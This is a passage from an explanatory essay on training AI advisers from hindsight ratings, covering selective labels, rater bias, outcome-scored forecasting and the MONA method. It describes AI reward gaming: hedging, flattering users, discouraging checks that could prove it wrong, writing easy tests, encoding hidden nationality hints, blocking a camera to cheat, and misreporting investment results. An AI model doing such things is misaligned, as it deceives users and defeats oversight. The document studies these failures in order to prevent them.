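If a buyer heeds the warning and doesn't buy, they will probably never learn that the gearbox failed for another owner. Even a fair buyer then has no evidence that the AI deserves credit. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), judges can learn whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if they release that defendant.

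In medicine, a warning can look mistaken because doctors acted on it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with severe infections. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The prediction then looks like a false alarm, so the program appears less accurate the better the treatment works.

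Voters also seem to overlook prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used election and spending data to show that voters reward the US president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, although a dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, Hartmann argues from an experiment in rural Malawi that voters do value effective preparedness but doubt that it will be effective. If users are similar, they might give the AI more credit when they see evidence that the danger was real.

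The effect on training depends on how people rate a warning when they never learn whether it was right. Suppose every buyer heeds warnings and gives them a score of $f$, but fairly gives agreement 5 if it proves right and 1 if it proves wrong. Contradicting then pays when

$$q > \frac{5-f}{4}$$

If $f$ is 3, the threshold is still 50%. If buyers give a 2 because they lost a car they liked and saw no benefit, the threshold rises to 75%. Warnings about sound cars also earn $f$, so the AI gets the same reward for a false alarm as for a correct warning.

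Discarding ratings from people who never learned the outcome can make the bias worse. Suppose half of users are open-minded, heed 80% of warnings and would rate a correct warning 5. The other half are stubborn, heed 20% and would rate it 2. The average across all users is 3.5, but the ratings that remain come from people who ignored the warning and saw the gearbox fail. Four-fifths of them are stubborn, so their average is 2.6. Training on that average raises the threshold from 62% to 71%.

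Developers could fill the gap by finding out what would have happened. For instance, a mechanic could inspect a sample of the cars that buyers rejected. When inspection is impossible, experts can estimate the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, evaluates a model against observed outcomes where they exist and against experts' estimates elsewhere. Those estimates are imperfect, and experts who know what the AI predicted might lean towards or against it. A simulation could also supply the missing outcome, but Liang and colleagues caution that a simple one may miss consequences that unfold in several stages.

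Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomized trials in which some hospitals or units use a prediction program and others do not. These trials measure whether the program helps patients without requiring anyone to judge whether each warning was right. However, they are expensive and can take years, by which time the program may be out of date.

### What long delays add

Waiting longer reveals more consequences but makes them harder to trace to one answer. By the time the gearbox fails, the buyer may have towed a heavy trailer or skipped a service. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives the example of a customer who receives too little stock and may reduce orders weeks later. Sales records also leave out shoppers who left because the shelf was empty.

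If unrelated events double the spread of ratings, a developer needs four times as many ratings to detect the same effect. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, warns that training therefore drifts towards plentiful signals such as engagement.

People also forget who thought of what. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants produced ideas and wrote them up with or without AI help. A week later, those who had used AI were worse at remembering whether an idea or text was their own, especially if AI had helped with only one of the two tasks. They also tended to be overconfident in their memories. A buyer might therefore remember the AI's warning as their own suspicion.

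Such mistakes do more harm when raters also give reduced credit. Suppose a correct contradiction earns 3 from raters who know it was right, but one in five raters misremembers who was right and scores accordingly. The average score for a correct contradiction falls to 2.6, and the average for a wrong agreement rises to 1.8. The other two scores also move closer together, and the threshold rises from 67% to 78%. If a third of raters misremember, a correct contradiction and a wrong agreement earn the same average, and the AI never contradicts anyone. Training then has the same effect as an outright penalty, even though no rater who remembers correctly imposes one. With fair raters, the same mistakes would leave the threshold at 50%.

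Many raters will stop answering. If 10% of those remaining drop out each month, 28% will be left after a year, and people who were embarrassed by a correct warning may be among the first to leave.

### What a model might learn instead of honesty

No study has yet trained a model on real people's hindsight ratings of correct contradictions. Predictions about what such a model would learn are therefore inferences from the scores and from how models have exploited other rewards.

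Hedging is one likely result. Suppose a vague answer, such as "it could be worth checking the gearbox", is always rated 3. With fair ratings, it never scores higher on average than the better of the two clear answers. But if a correct contradiction is also rated only 3, the vague answer scores higher on average than a clear warning whenever the AI is less than certain, and higher than agreement whenever $q$ is above 50%. The AI would then hedge even when it was 95% sure that a warning was correct. This would be hard to spot, because hedging is the honest response when an AI is unsure.

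The AI might also let the user take the credit. It could ask what the buyer thinks of a gap in the service history, so that the buyer finds the problem without feeling corrected. That seems like good teaching if the buyer actually finds it. Telling a buyer who suspected nothing that "you were right to worry about the gearbox" would be flattery, though it might earn a higher score.

Worse, the AI might learn to agree only with users who resent correction, as Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment suggests. It could also raise its average rating by discouraging checks that might prove it wrong, such as a mechanic's inspection.

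### Ways to correct the ratings

A developer could record the user's forecast before the AI gives its advice. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people misremember their predictions after learning the outcome, and a written record would stop buyers from claiming they had suspected the gearbox all along. The record would not make them less annoyed, and stating a view might make some of them defend it harder. This method would also add a question to every conversation.

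Recording the AI's confidence would also help. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) argues that feedback based only on results confuses what happened with whether the AI could have anticipated it. If the AI gave the gearbox a 60% chance of failing, a rater can judge whether the service history justified that figure.

Telling raters to ignore the outcome is easy but would probably do little, since such instructions hardly helped in Fischhoff's experiment, though it did not test an instruction to set pride aside. It may work better to ask raters separately whether the AI was right, whether its reasoning was sound and whether its tone was acceptable. The developer could then use the first answer to train accuracy and the last to train style, although resentment might still affect all three answers.

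Uninvolved raters have no mistake of their own to defend. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who write a prompt and then rate the answers reward agreement more than independent raters do, partly because any mistake in the prompt is their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared recruited annotators with users and crowdworkers, and their results fit that conjecture, though the groups judged different conversations.

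Uninvolved raters are still prone to hindsight bias, but this may matter less for training than it seems. If hindsight bias lowers the rating of every correct answer by one point, *a* and *c* both fall from 5 to 4 and the threshold stays at 50%. The larger problems are that someone has to pay these raters, show them private conversations and tell them what happened, and that they may still not know what the user wanted.

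To save money, a developer could have uninvolved raters score only a sample and use the results to adjust the remaining user scores. If users give correct contradictions an average of 3 and uninvolved raters give them 5, the developer adds 2. But a fair user's 5 would become 7, lowering the threshold for contradicting that user to 40%, and the AI would contradict them too readily.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method lowers the reward for answers that endorse a false belief by just enough to stop training from making such answers more common. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in training. The method requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, and a model may learn to agree in ways the program misses. It also requires knowing that the belief was false, which is easier once the outcome is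 known.

### Scoring answers without a rater

Developers can avoid raters altogether by scoring the AI's forecasts against what actually happened. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model this way on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model gave a probability $p$ that an event would happen and received the reward

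$$R = -(p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This reward favours honesty. If the gearbox has a 70% chance of failing, a forecast of 70% earns −0.21 on average. Telling a confident buyer that the chance is only 20% earns −0.46.

When the researchers combined seven forecasts for each of 1,265 new questions, the model's average squared error was 0.190. The error was 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices were more accurate than all three, with an error of 0.151.

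A standard training method that rescales the rewards for each question made the model overconfident, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Without the rescaling, the figure was 8%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched languages, so Turtel and colleagues had to add penalties for such output.

*Future-as-Label* used a similar reward with a larger model. A separate language model determined what had happened without seeing the forecasts, so the forecaster could not earn points by influencing it. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The forecasts reached only days to several weeks ahead, and all the training questions had yes-or-no answers that were already settled. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead uses a live environment that rewards agents for forecasts about future events.

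This is the most direct way to correct for a rater's pride, but it works only for the factual part of advice. It can train an AI to estimate the risk of a gearbox failure, but not to explain the risk kindly or judge whether the buyer should accept it.

It also works poorly when a forecast changes the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a program that puts some patients' chance of surviving lung failure at 9%. Hospitals then deny them a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, more of them die, and retraining lowers the estimate to 0%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a program can harm patients even if it remains accurate after doctors start using it. An AI that tells a founder their business will fail may likewise be right only because the founder gives up.

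### Whether ratings should depend on outcomes at all

Liang and colleagues want raters to see outcomes because an AI can mislead people about the future. But in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry that an AI rewarded for outcomes may learn a multi-step scheme that earns high ratings in a way its overseers would reject if they understood it.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes how credit reaches each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action earns credit for rewards that arrive later. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

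$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

The AI can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its bad programs could pass. With MONA, its measured scores were lower, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

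In another experiment directly relevant to hindsight, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, but MONA prevented this. The hints came back when the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it.

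Farquhar and colleagues use this result to argue against using Liang and colleagues' approach for future systems that outperform people. They would instead rely on foresight and use other methods to help overseers recognize flattery. They acknowledge that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because sycophancy takes only one step. In 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

MONA also depends on a good overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined a simple game in which an AI can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original researchers' data, the AI cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one trained on examples. In the best run, the AI still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the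 time. The training was very short, so the AI may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task.

If the overseer is the user, MONA brings back the problem that hindsight ratings were meant to solve. A buyer who is 80% sure that the car is sound will give a low approval score to a correct warning that it isn't. The overseer could instead be a mechanic or, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest for difficult judgments, a research team or prediction market. Their scores would take longer to get, but training can be delayed until they arrive.

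The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether the AI can influence what raters later see. An AI that answers a single question about a gearbox has no later steps in which to hide a mistake, so rating it in hindsight carries little risk of encouraging a long scheme. An AI that manages someone's savings for a year and writes the progress reports has many such steps. If its reward depends on how satisfied the client is at the end of the year, it could learn to choose investments whose losses appear after that, or to write reports that overstate its results.

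Developers could combine the approaches by using outcomes to find out which overseers forecast well, then rewarding the AI only for their approval. A mechanic who has correctly predicted many gearbox failures could judge the warning before anyone buys the car. The buyer's pride would not affect the score, and the AI would gain nothing by influencing what the buyer later sees. The AI could still gain by misleading the mechanic, so the mechanic should inspect the car as well as the AI's explanation.
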